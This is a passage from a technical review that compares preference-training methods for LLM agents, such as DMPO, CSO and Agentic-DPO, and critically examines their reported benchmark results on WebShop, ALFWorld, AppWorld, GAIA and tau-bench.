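Shi and colleagues noticed that the SFT model often repeated actions or produced meaningless words. In what they call the noisy setting, they used these runs as the rejected examples. In the clean setting, they removed them and used the rest.

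### The clean setting

Shi and colleagues ran SFT, ETO and DMPO themselves and copied the scores for their other baselines, including RFT, PPO and Best-of-10, from Song and colleagues. The table shows who obtained each score and adds Song and colleagues' own SFT and ETO results. All scores are for Llama-2-7B-Chat, converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Who ran it | WebShop | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen |
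|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Shi and colleagues | 63.1 | 56.8 | 56.0 |
| ETO | Shi and colleagues | 69.8 | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| DMPO | Shi and colleagues | 70.1 | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT | Song and colleagues | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 |
| RFT | Song and colleagues | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 |
| ETO | Song and colleagues | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 |

DMPO improves on its own SFT baseline by 7.0, 15.6 and 5.7 points, and beats the copied RFT scores by 6.5, 0.8 and 7.4 points. On seen ScienceWorld tasks, RFT started from a much stronger SFT model and went from 67.4 to 71.6, while DMPO went from 56.8 to 72.4. It's impossible to tell from this how either method would have done from the other's starting model.

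DMPO leads ETO by 0.3, 3.9 and 0.6 points. Shi and colleagues give spreads of 0.2 to 0.5 points for these scores, so only the seen ScienceWorld gap is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The ETO scores that Song and colleagues report are higher than DMPO's on both ScienceWorld test sets, so the SFT model's setup and the data affected the result at least as much as the change of loss did. The loss is also not the only difference within Shi and colleagues' own experiment, because they describe ETO as exploring repeatedly to improve its pairs and don't say that DMPO does the same.

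(One of the copied rows contains a slip. Song and colleagues give the untrained model 3.8 and 3.1 out of 100 on ScienceWorld, but these appear in the DMPO paper as 0.380 and 0.310 out of 1. The paper's statement that every fine-tuning method improved on the untrained model by at least 49% seems to come from this error, since 0.568 is 49% more than 0.380.)

### The noisy setting

The noisy setting is a better comparison of the DPO and DMPO losses because Shi and colleagues trained with both on the same kind of pairs. They averaged the results over three random seeds.

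| Model and loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, DPO | 64.1 ± 0.2 | 60.1 ± 0.4 | 57.6 ± 0.1 | 47.4 ± 0.4 | 54.0 ± 0.5 |
| Llama-2, DMPO | 66.6 ± 0.7 | 61.9 ± 0.3 | 58.4 ± 0.5 | 43.3 ± 0.4 | 55.0 ± 0.4 |
| Mistral, DPO | 63.7 ± 0.7 | 70.0 ± 0.3 | 62.9 ± 0.8 | 74.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 0.4 |
| Mistral, DMPO | 64.3 ± 0.8 | 70.8 ± 1.5 | 65.1 ± 0.4 | 74.2 ± 1.2 | 88.8 ± 0.0 |

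DMPO scores 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than plain DPO in eight of ten comparisons. But the largest gap in the table favors plain DPO, which scores 4.1 points higher with Llama-2 on seen ALFWorld tasks, a difference of about six of 140 tasks. Shi and colleagues don't explain this case. DMPO's average advantage across all ten comparisons is 0.6 points. With Mistral, most of the gaps are no larger than the variation between seeds.

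Tuning may account for part of such a small advantage. Shi and colleagues searched nine values of $\beta$ and ten of the discount factor $\gamma$, which gives DMPO up to 90 combinations, while plain DPO has only $\beta$ to tune. Trying more combinations raises the chance of a lucky score unless the search uses tasks separate from the test tasks.

With either loss, Shi and colleagues' Llama-2 agent scored well below the 60.0 and 67.2 that Song and colleagues' SFT model reached on the same ALFWorld test sets. Shi and colleagues report no SFT score for ALFWorld, so we can't tell whether the noisy pairs damaged their agent or it was weaker to begin with.

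Replacing the noisy rejected runs with clean ones helped far more than replacing the loss. DMPO with Llama-2 gained 3.5 points on WebShop and 10.5 and 3.3 points on ScienceWorld. A model can learn to avoid gibberish without learning anything about which product to buy, so it can learn more from a rejected run that at least attempts the task. But the clean runs may also have differed in number or length, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

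### Discount and length

Shi and colleagues varied the discount factor $\gamma$ on WebShop to test DMPO's weighting of turns. For both base models, a small $\gamma$ worked best when the rejected runs were noisy, and a larger one worked best when they were clean. A small $\gamma$ puts nearly all the weight on the first few turns, which limits the harm from a run that degenerates later. When the rejected runs are sensible throughout, their later turns contain useful information, and a larger $\gamma$ lets the model learn from it.

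In another experiment, on ScienceWorld with Mistral, they sorted the noisy runs into three groups by maximum length and used the same number of pairs from each. DPO's score fell quickly as the rejected runs got longer, while DMPO's fell much less. They attribute this to length normalisation, but the weights may be a simpler explanation. Plain DPO counts the extra turns of a degenerate run in full, while DMPO gives them very little weight when $\gamma$ is small. Developers could get much of the same benefit by cutting off or discarding runs that have started to loop, as the clean setting does.

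### Mathematics agents that learn from their own attempts

Xiong and colleagues use a verifier to label both trajectories in each pair, and include no expert trajectories. Their agents write code to solve mathematics problems, with up to six turns per problem. For each problem, they sample 30 attempts, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model. A program checks the final answers, and they pair one random correct attempt with one random wrong one.

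The answer check passed some attempts in which the code had failed, because the models had memorised the answers. Xiong and colleagues removed attempts with correct answers if the last code output showed an error that the model had ignored.

They started from SFT models trained on a subset of 510,000 solutions written by a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B. They then ran three rounds of preference training on separate sets of questions, with 15,000 to 20,000 pairs in each, and used 1,000 held-out questions to choose when to stop. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (1,319 grade-school word problems) and MATH (5,000 harder problems), in that order. "Unmasked DPO" also trains on the Python interpreter's output, which multi-turn DPO masks.

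| Base model | SFT | RFT | Unmasked DPO | Multi-turn DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 79.2 / 47.3 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 84.2 / 52.6 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

Multi-turn DPO beats SFT by 2.2 to 6.4 points and RFT by 1.7 to 4.7 across eight comparisons with each. This is better evidence for using failures than the ETO or DMPO results, because the pairs come only from the model and the verifier. The number of rounds doesn't explain the whole lead, because Gemma-1.1 had already reached 81.5 and 49.1 after one round, 2.3 and 1.8 points above RFT.

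RFT may have had little left to add because, as Xiong and colleagues point out, their SFT stage was itself a form of rejection sampling, so the models had already been trained on many selected solutions. They conclude that, after such a stage, methods that also use failures make better use of new samples. This does not mean that failures are always more useful than successes.

Masking also matters, since multi-turn DPO without it keeps only about half of its lead over RFT on Gemma-1.1. A model shouldn't be trained to predict error messages, which can be very long when the code is badly written.

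### When the lead over RFT shrinks

The lead depended heavily on the reference model. Xiong and colleagues normally replace it after each round with the model they have just trained. When they kept the original SFT model as the reference, Gemma-1.1 scored 79.9 and 48.0, only 0.7 points above RFT on each test. Replacing the reference lets changes accumulate over rounds because the model is no longer pulled back towards its starting point.

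More attempts per question raised the scores, up to a point. In the first round, 60% of the questions had at least one correct attempt with six attempts each, 83.0% with 12 and 92.5% with 30. The final GSM8K scores were 82.0, 83.5 and 83.9. On MATH, six attempts gave 49.2, and both 12 and 30 gave 51.2. Sampling only from the current model reduced the GSM8K score from 83.9 to 83.1 and the MATH score from 51.2 to 49.5. By the last round, 76% of that model's attempts were correct, up from 47%, and they had become less varied, so including some older, different mistakes made the pairs more useful.

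Adding an SFT term to the loss to guard against likelihood displacement helped a lightly trained model but not a well-trained one. In the third round, the term kept the log-probability of the chosen attempts at −126 instead of −166, but accuracy fell from 83.9 to 81.7 on GSM8K and from 51.2 to 49.5 on MATH. For a well-trained model, a lower probability for the chosen attempts need not mean worse answers. When Xiong and colleagues started from a model with only 100 steps of SFT, one round with the term gave 61.0 on GSM8K and 30.1 on MATH, compared with 57.8 and 27.9 without it. The learning rate was also critical. At $10^{-6}$, the rate ETO uses, the agent's reasoning collapsed after a few steps, and they settled on rates between $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $4 \times 10^{-7}$.

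The preference-trained model's advantage over the SFT model largely disappeared when the agent could make more than 16 attempts at a question and needed only one correct answer. Preference training made the agent more likely to use a solution it could already find, but apparently didn't enable it to solve new kinds of problem.

These agents also work in an unusually convenient environment. They take few turns, the interpreter behaves predictably, and each question has one stored answer.

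### An independent test on AppWorld

AppWorld is a much less convenient benchmark that simulates everyday apps such as email, payments, music and shopping. The agent operates them by writing Python code, often over dozens of turns. Unit tests then check that the agent made the requested changes and no others, and that its answer is right if the task asks for one. Each scenario comes in three variants.

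Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on AppWorld with a wide range of methods, including DMPO. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the stricter percentage of scenarios in which the agent solved all three task variants. The normal test set has 168 tasks, and the challenge set has 417 longer tasks, which may involve apps that did not appear in training.

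| Training | Normal: tasks | Normal: scenarios | Challenge: tasks | Challenge: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on gold traces | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| RFT, one round | 47.9 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 11.4 |
| Repeated RFT (expert iteration) | 58.3 | 36.8 | 32.8 | 17.6 |
| DMPO | 59.0 | 36.6 | 36.3 | 18.4 |
| DPO with tree search | 57.0 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| PPO | 50.8 | 28.9 | 26.4 | 10.5 |
| RLOO | 57.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 17.4 |
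| GRPO | 58.0 | 36.8 | 39.5 | 22.4 |
| LOOP, whole trajectory | 53.3 | 33.6 | 27.7 | 13.0 |
| LOOP, per turn | 64.1 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 26.5 |
| LOOP, per token | 71.3 | 53.6 | 45.7 | 26.6 |

The odd result for SFT on gold traces has a plausible explanation. The traces come from AppWorld's official solutions, rewritten as a series of turns. Whoever wrote a solution already knew each app's functions and their arguments, so the trace is unlikely to show lookups or recovery from failed calls. An ordinary agent on AppWorld does both repeatedly. A model that imitates the traces learns to call functions without looking them up, as if it had the solution writer's knowledge. When a call then fails, the model is in a state that no gold trace contains.

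RFT trains on the model's own successes, in which the model had to find the information it needed, and reaches 47.9%. Those successes show that the untrained model could already solve some of the training tasks, so training on gold traces probably destroyed ability the model had. SFT is a poor baseline when it means imitating an expert with knowledge the agent lacks, and beating it by 53 points is almost no evidence in DMPO's favour.

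### DMPO against repeated RFT

Chen and colleagues changed how DMPO gets its data. The model in training keeps producing new attempts, which are labeled chosen or rejected depending on whether their score passes a threshold. Their experiment therefore tests the DMPO loss on verifier results, which Shi and colleagues' experiments did not do. It does not test the original recipe, which used expert trajectories.

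DMPO beats a single round of RFT by 11.1 points on normal tasks and 9.9 on challenge tasks. Much of this advantage seems to come from fresh data. Expert iteration repeats RFT, each time collecting successes from the improved model, and scores only 0.7 points below DMPO on normal tasks, a difference of about one task. On normal scenarios, it scores 0.2 points higher than DMPO. On the challenge set, DMPO leads expert iteration by 3.5 points on tasks, or about 15 of 417, and by 0.8 points on scenarios.

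The near tie on normal tasks fits the theoretical result that DPO and RFT start out in the same direction when both trajectories in each pair come from the model. Xiong and colleagues found a steadier advantage on mathematics, but their models had already trained on a large set of selected solutions. Together, the two experiments suggest that using failures gives a modest gain over well-run RFT, though the gain may not appear everywhere.

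DMPO scores close to several online methods. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) compares each attempt's score with the average score of the other attempts at the same task. If three of eight attempts passed, each pass would get 1 − 2/7 ≈ 0.71 and each failure 0 − 3/7 ≈ −0.43. DMPO scores 1.8 points higher than RLOO on normal tasks and 0.4 lower on challenge tasks. It scores 1 point higher than GRPO on normal tasks and 3.2 lower on challenge tasks.

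The per-token form of LOOP, the method Chen and colleagues propose, beats DMPO by 12.3 and 9.4 points on the two test sets. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that LOOP combines RLOO's comparison with PPO's clipping, which limits how far an update can move the model and so allows several updates on the same attempts. Online training doesn't always beat DMPO, since PPO and the whole-trajectory form of LOOP both score below it. LOOP scores 18 points higher on both test sets when it applies its update per token rather than per trajectory. Chen and colleagues had more reason to refine LOOP than its rivals, so better tuning of DMPO might narrow the gap.

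The same comparison appears in *HyperAgent* (Zhai, Tan and colleagues, 2026), but it doesn't seem to be a replication. The figures for the trained methods match to the decimal, except that DMPO's score on challenge scenarios is 13.7 instead of 18.4. The 13.7 looks like a copying error, because it is also the score of DPO with tree search, one row above in the table. AppWorld therefore provides only one independent test of DMPO.

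### What later work kept

Later researchers kept the environments but mostly moved to online training. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses WebShop and ALFWorld, alongside AppWorld, and reports improvements over GRPO of up to 22% on WebShop and up to 14% on ALFWorld. WebShop remains difficult without specific training. Qwen3.5-397B, a model more than 50 times the size of Llama-2-7B, succeeded on only 17.2% of WebShop tasks.

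*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) calls online reinforcement learning the dominant way to build specialised agents. On AppWorld, its 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent, trained only on final outcomes, reaches 86.9% on the normal test set and 67.6% on the challenge set. DMPO reached 59.0% and 36.3% with a model more than twice as large but a generation older, so the difference reflects progress in base models as well as in training.

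Preference training still uses failures, but its pairs have become more specific. *DeLoop* (2026) builds pairs from the kind of repetition that Shi and colleagues treated as noise. When an agent repeats an action and gets the same result, the repeated action becomes the rejected side, and the action that later breaks the loop becomes the chosen one. *DeLoop* labels these pairs from the repetition alone, without checking whether the task succeeded.

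*DeLoop* tested this on CodeGym with agents that summarise their history to save space. Summarising had raised the loop rate of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 29.0% to 57.3%. Training on the pairs cut the loop rate to 6.1% and the number of steps per task to about a third, but did not change task success. Success rose by 7.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 7.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

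## Experiments that compare decisions from the same state

Two whole trajectories usually differ in many places, and the final score doesn't show which difference mattered. If the environment can return to an earlier state, developers can test one decision directly by *branching*. They restore the state, have the agent try a different action, let it finish the task and run the final check. The resulting preference pair consists of two actions taken in the same state after the same history.

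### How branching labels a decision

In Rossi's case, developers could restore the shop's database and the conversation to just before the eighth action. In one branch, the agent calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone. In another, it asks whether he wants to exchange anything else. The agent then finishes both conversations. If the first fails and the second passes, the question becomes the chosen action and the premature call the rejected one. The later actions determine the label, but DPO trains only on the two alternatives for the eighth action. The identity check happened before the branches split, so the loss never penalises it.

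Branching also avoids the dispute about normalising terms. Both actions start from the same state, so the value of that state cancels. The comparison then depends only on the value of each action, including everything that follows from it, which can be estimated from the finished runs.

The estimate depends on which policy finishes the run. In the theory, the best possible policy continues after each action, but in practice the current model does. If the model can't follow up a good action, the branch fails and the action may become the rejected one in a preference pair. This is arguably useful, since there is little point in teaching an agent the first step of a plan it can't complete.

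One run per branch is also a noisy measurement. Suppose the model would pass 70% of the time after action A and 50% of the time after action B. With one run each, A passes and B fails 35% of the time, while the reverse happens 15% of the time. The remaining 50% are ties, which give no preference pair, so 30% of the pairs rank the worse action higher. More runs per branch reduce this error but require more compute.

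Restoring a state is easy in a code sandbox or a simulated database and often impossible on a live website. With a simulated customer, developers can restore the conversation, but the model that plays the customer may answer differently the second time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a web agent, describes a method that doesn't require restoring states. The method groups steps from separate attempts by goal and page state, then pairs an action that a step-by-step checker passed with one that it failed in the same group. Two attempts can reach the same page by different routes, so the pair is fair only if the earlier steps don't affect what the agent should do next.

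When several branches from the same state succeed, ordinary pairing does not compare them with each other, but it can still pair each one, as the chosen branch, with a failed branch. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) instead trains on all the branches at once, so that the model keeps every successful alternative and does not learn an arbitrary ranking among them.

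Developers must also choose where to branch, because trying alternatives at every turn of a long task takes a lot of compute. *BranPO* (2026), which uses branching inside online reinforcement learning, reports that search agents' errors concentrate near the end of a run, so it reuses the early part and samples new endings. If that holds more widely, DMPO emphasizes the wrong turns for search agents, because it gives the first turns the most weight.

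### What 1,150 pairs add to 30,395 demonstrations

Davinci-Tool, which Yuan and colleagues built from Qwen3-Coder-30B, had the largest supervised stage in these experiments. They first fine-tuned it for four epochs on 30,395 demonstrations that were generated with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and had passed a verifier. Then they branched from the fine-tuned model's own runs.

For each task, the model first completes one run, always choosing its most probable output. Yuan and colleagues keep up to ten decision points from this run. At each one, they restore the environment, sample two alternative decisions and let the model finish from each, again with its most probable outputs. A task therefore takes at most 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 runs. Only the decision is sampled at random, so in a deterministic environment, repeating the same branch would give the same label. But each label still depends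 on one continuation, and a harmless change of wording could lead the model to act differently afterward and reverse the result.

This produced 1,150 pairs. Collecting them would have taken about 2,400 complete runs even if every decision point had given a pair, and the true number must be higher because many branches end in ties. The paper doesn't give the number of tasks tried, so the yield is unknown. The training itself is small by comparison. The chosen and rejected actions average 68 and 70 tokens, so about 160,000 tokens in total enter the loss.

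The table gives scores on three benchmarks kept out of training. BFCL (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) tests tool calls over several turns, and MCP-Atlas tests the use of a wide range of real tool servers. The last column gives the change from DPO as a number of tasks.

| Test | Tasks | Untrained | After SFT | After DPO | Tasks gained from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | 114 | 68.7 | 73.7 | 79.8 | 7 |
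| τ²-bench, telecom | 114 | 36.0 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 0 |
| BFCL, basic | 200 | 43.0 | 71.5 | 72.5 | 2 |
| BFCL, long context | 200 | 36.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 2 |
| BFCL, missing function | 200 | 17.0 | 63.0 | 61.5 | −3 |
| BFCL, missing parameter | 200 | 25.5 | 47.0 | 55.0 | 16 |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 16.9 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 3 |

On average, SFT raises τ²-bench from 52.4 to 85.1, BFCL from 30.4 to 60.6 and MCP-Atlas from 16.9 to 52.8. DPO adds another 3.1, 2.2 and 3.4 points, so SFT accounts for more than 90% of the total gain on each benchmark. Changing the SFT data also had a larger effect than adding DPO. The same model fine-tuned on Toucan-1.5M, a larger public collection, scored 7.4, 18.7 and 30.3 points lower than with the new demonstrations.

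The DPO gain is also narrow. Nearly all of the improvement on BFCL comes from tasks where a required parameter is missing. In these tasks the agent has to notice that it can't make the call yet, a single decision of the kind an agent should learn well from branching. However, the score fell slightly on tasks where a required function is missing, which seem to require similar restraint.

The retail gain may not be real. An appendix that compares the untrained model with the SFT model task by task lists 91 retail successes for the SFT model, or 79.8%. In the main results, the SFT model scores 73.7% and reaches 79.8% only after DPO. On MCP-Atlas, the appendix lists 49 successes for the SFT model, while the main results list 47 before DPO and 50 after. If the appendix figures come from a second run of the SFT model, much of the gain on both benchmarks is within the variation between runs. The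 appendix may instead be based on the wrong model's records, in which case the reported gain still holds.

Yuan and colleagues also don't report a control with extra supervised training. The obvious control would train the SFT model to imitate the 1,150 chosen actions without the rejected ones. Without this control, the experiment can't show whether comparing chosen and rejected actions helped, or whether a few more verified examples at difficult points would have done as much.

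### Searching failed runs for the decision that mattered

When an experiment branches from every decision, most of its runs start at steps where nothing was wrong. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start from failures and use a stronger model to guess which steps to examine. Their agent, CK-Pro-8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B already fine-tuned on agent trajectories. It answers research questions by searching the web, reading files and writing code.

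The method, Critical Step Optimization (CSO), works as follows:

1. The agent attempts training tasks, and only the failed runs are kept for the next step.
2. At each step of a failed run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions.
3. Claude also scores the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the original scores below 0.45 and at least one alternative scores above 0.65.
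4. The agent continues from each high-scoring alternative and finishes the task by itself.
5. If the final answer is correct, that alternative becomes the chosen action and the agent's original action the rejected one.

The final check therefore takes precedence over the judge, which only saves work. Li and colleagues compared CSO with several other ways of training the same agent. Step-DPO uses the judge's scores at every step without finishing the runs. IPR (Iterative step-level Process Refinement) also compares steps, but labels them from the outcomes of finished runs. The tests were the 103 text-only questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 100 questions from XBench-DeepSearch.

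| Training | GAIA, text only | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting model) | 35.9 | 23.0 |
| RFT | 34.9 | 20.0 |
| ETO | 38.9 | 22.0 |
| Step-DPO | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| IPR | 44.6 | 24.0 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 29.0 |

CSO leads SFT on GAIA by 13.6 points, or 14 questions, but leads IPR by only five questions. On XBench it answers four more questions correctly than Step-DPO. With about 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of roughly 5 points from the choice of questions alone. Li and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the error from variation between runs but not the error from the choice of questions. A language model graded the answers against the stored ones, which is less exact than a database comparison.

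RFT did not improve this agent. With ETO, it answered three more questions correctly on GAIA and one fewer on XBench. The low RFT score is not very surprising, because the agent's earlier training already covered the tasks on which it then collected its own successes. Xiong and colleagues found a similarly small effect after a similar training stage in mathematics.

The ablations (versions with one part removed or changed) support checking the outcome. Without the finished runs, Claude's scores alone produced 4,126 pairs and a GAIA score of 43.6. With them, 671 pairs gave 49.5. Checking every alternative without first using the scores gave 1,967 pairs and 48.5, so the judge made the search cheaper but hardly changed the result. (Li and colleagues say that CSO needs supervision at only 16% of steps. This figure matches 671 out of 4,126, which is the share of the judge's pairs that survived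 the check and not a share of all steps.)

Some of these "critical" steps may not matter, because the agent's original action failed in a single attempt and the method never reran it. Suppose the agent passes 40% of the time whatever it does at a step. If it fails the first time and then tries five alternatives, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.6^5\approx92\%$, and the method would wrongly record the step as critical. Claude's scores should filter out many such cases, but rerunning the original action a few times would be a better test.

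### How much the stronger model contributes

The chosen actions in CSO come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 62.1 on the same GAIA questions. Another ablation kept the steps the same and varied which model produced the chosen and rejected actions in each pair.

| Chosen action | Rejected action | GAIA, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's | Claude's | 46.6 |
| The agent's own | The agent's own | 42.7 |
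| Claude's | The agent's own | 49.5 |

When both the preferred and rejected actions were the agent's own, it still scored 6.8 points higher than with SFT and 7.8 points higher than with RFT. This is the most relevant result for developers who have a verifier but no stronger model, although Claude still selected the steps. The other half of CSO's gain came from giving the agent better actions to imitate.

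CSO improved less with teachers other than Claude. On the easiest GAIA questions, where SFT scored 46.2%, CSO scored 53.8% with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, 56.4% with Qwen3-235B and 61.5% with Claude. These percentages imply 39 questions, so each teacher's result is only one or two correct answers above the next lower one.

Li and colleagues don't report what happens if the agent only imitates the 671 chosen actions. Their RFT baseline uses the agent's own successes, so it doesn't test this. An SFT run on Claude's verified corrections would show how much the rejected actions add and would need no new data.

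Their cost comparison has a similar gap. They estimate that, beyond the tokens used for the agent's own attempts, each round takes about 141 million tokens for Step-DPO, 168 million for CSO and 212 million for ETO. ETO's figure covers sampling complete expert trajectories, which many developers already have. They say CSO's figure covers the judge's scoring and the extra runs, but they don't mention the five alternatives that Claude writes at each step. Tokens are also a poor measure of cost here, because a token from Claude costs far more than one from an 8-billion-parameter model.

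Li and colleagues also trained with ETO, IPR and CSO for several rounds. On the easiest GAIA questions, ETO improved at first but was below the SFT model by the third round. IPR reached 56.4 and stayed there, while CSO reached 61.5 by the second round and held it in the third. Song and colleagues saw ETO decline in the same way and attributed it to overfitting on the reused expert trajectories. Li and colleagues attribute it to the penalty on good actions in failed runs. Their result fits both explanations, because CSO doesn't penalise those actions and it also collects new pairs at new steps in each round, which would reduce overfitting.

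### Comparing decisions without a verifier

*Agentic-DPO* takes much less compute because it needs neither finished runs nor a verifier. At each state in an expert trajectory, it samples the model's next action without executing it, and treats the expert's action as better. In the state where the expert asks Rossi whether he wants anything else, a harmless product lookup would become a rejected action, just like the premature exchange call. The method therefore relies on the expert's action being better than the model's most probable alternative, not merely different from it.

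It is a useful comparison for the verifier-based methods because it uses no outcome labels. Each score below is an average over three seeds, and the models are the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. StableToolBench tests tool calls, and τ-bench retail uses the shop from Rossi's case.

| Training | StableToolBench, 2B | StableToolBench, 9B | τ-bench retail, 2B | τ-bench retail, 9B |
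|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1 | 78.5 | 18.0 | 21.7 |
| SFT on augmented data | 83.4 | 92.2 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| DFT | 85.2 | 93.0 | 25.4 | 33.0 |
| ETO | 85.3 | 92.5 | 28.5 | 20.9 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 88.6 | 32.1 | 40.0 |
| *Agentic-DPO* | 90.9 | 94.1 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

The augmented data are the reformatted and renamed tool calls that *Agentic-DPO* also trains on, so SFT on these data (the second row) is the fairer baseline. On StableToolBench, it closes 78% of the gap between plain SFT and *Agentic-DPO* for the 2B model and 88% for the 9B model, without rejected examples. Most of the gain between the first and last rows therefore comes from better supervised data rather than the preference loss.

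The two improvements overlap, though. *Agentic-DPO* still reached 88.0 on the 2B model without the augmentation. The augmentation mattered more when the test used renamed tools or reworded instructions, raising the score from 76.6 to 85.5.

On τ-bench, the augmented data raise the 9B model's score from 21.7 to 23.8, closing only 11% of the gap to 41.4. This benchmark requires a long conversation to go right from start to finish, and variety in the call format apparently helps much less. DFT, which keeps supervised training but weights its loss differently, reaches 33.0 and closes more than half of the gap. Neither supervised variant closes the remaining 8.4 points, which is the best evidence in this experiment that contrasting the expert's decision with the model's own mistake is useful.

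*Agentic-DPO* fails without enough supervised training. With no SFT stage, accuracy was 0% on two models because none of their sampled actions was a readable tool call. Without the SFT term in the preference loss, the 2B model ended up 10.9 points below SFT on augmented data, and Gemma3-4B ended up 9.9 points below. The preference term improved these models only when combined with the SFT term. A stricter control would give the SFT baseline as many extra supervised updates as the preference stage contains, but the paper doesn't report whether its baseline received them.

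Some other comparisons are less reliable. The 2B model trained on augmented data scores 81.1 on the altered version of StableToolBench in the main results. In a separate robustness test that should use the same alterations, it scores about 61, with a spread of more than 20 points between seeds. The advantage of preference training on altered tasks is therefore about 4 points or about 25, depending on which score is right.

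The τ-bench scores may also be inflated. The expert trajectories and the retail test tasks both come from the benchmark's release, and the paper doesn't explain how training and test tasks were kept apart. Any overlap would raise the scores of all the trained models, so it would affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between methods.

### Stability and cost against whole-run methods

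On τ-bench with the 9B model, ETO averaged 20.9 over three seeds with a standard deviation of 11.8, compared with a deviation of 3.5 for *Agentic-DPO*. At least one ETO run must have gone badly, and at least one probably scored well above SFT. With the 2B and 4B models, ETO beat SFT by 10.5 and 12.2 points. Training on whole-trajectory pairs can evidently work on this benchmark, but a developer who trains only once takes a considerable risk of a poor result.

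GRPO, which uses the verifier on new attempts, scored 40.0 ± 2.5, and *Agentic-DPO* scored 41.4 ± 3.5. The difference is well within the spread. *Agentic-DPO* led by 3.1 points with each of the smaller models. So on this test, labels from the expert's choices worked about as well as the outcomes of complete attempts.

*Agentic-DPO* also took much less time per step than GRPO. Its steps took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while GRPO's took 13.6 times as long because GRPO has to produce complete conversations before each update. The ratio for a whole training run depends on how many steps each method needs. These figures also leave out the effort of obtaining expert trajectories, which GRPO needs only for its starting model and *Agentic-DPO* needs throughout.

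On StableToolBench, sampling more than two to four actions per state helped little, and with a quarter of the expert trajectories, the 2B model matched the accuracy of SFT on all of the augmented data. Resampling the rejected actions from the current model improved the 2B model for several rounds before it began to overfit, while one round was enough for the 9B model.

Preference training may also help with unfamiliar tools. SFT on ToolACE, a public set of tool calls, lowered a 9B model's score on the live part of an earlier version of BFCL from 56.1 to 51.5. With *Agentic-DPO* on the same data, the model scored 57.2, only about one point higher than before training. SFT seems to have taught the model habits of the training set that didn't carry over, and the preference stage avoided most of that damage.

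### One decision, several, or the whole run

A single action may be too small a unit to compare. In ALFWorld, fetching an apple from the fridge means walking there, opening the door and taking the apple, and none of these actions has much value without the others. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore also build preference pairs from groups of actions. They call the method Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL).

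GPT-4o divides each expert trajectory into subtasks. From the start of each subtask, the SFT model generates its own group of actions, with the same number of actions as the expert's group. Each group's score is the average result when the model finishes the task five times from the point where the group ends. Training combines an SFT term with three DPO losses, one each for whole trajectories, comparisons at single steps, and groups. It starts with pairs of short groups whose scores are far apart, then adds longer groups and pairs with closer scores.

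Five runs give only a rough score. If the true chance of success is 50%, the standard error is 0.22 for the average of five pass-or-fail results and 0.32 for the difference between two such averages. A single action rarely changes the chance of success by that much, so many step-level comparisons are mostly noise. A group of actions can make a larger difference, which is easier to detect with five runs.

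Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the table shows the 7B results. In InterCode-SQL, the agent answers database questions by writing queries. The average also includes the success rates on WebShop and InterCode-SQL.

| Training | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | WebShop | InterCode-SQL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.6 | 73.6 | 60.6 | 66.7 | 60.9 |
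| RFT | 71.4 | 72.6 | 61.2 | 68.0 | 62.2 |
| ETO | 72.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 68.3 | 63.5 |
| IPR | 73.1 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 68.9 | 63.8 |
| HPL | 82.6 | 84.1 | 63.0 | 70.4 | 67.3 |

HPL beats SFT by 6.3 points on average, mostly because of its gains on ALFWorld, where tasks can take up to 30 turns. In the other two environments, tasks can take up to 10 turns and HPL gains 2 to 4 points. This is consistent with finer comparisons helping most on long tasks, but ALFWorld tasks also divide more naturally into subtasks, so length may not be the only reason.

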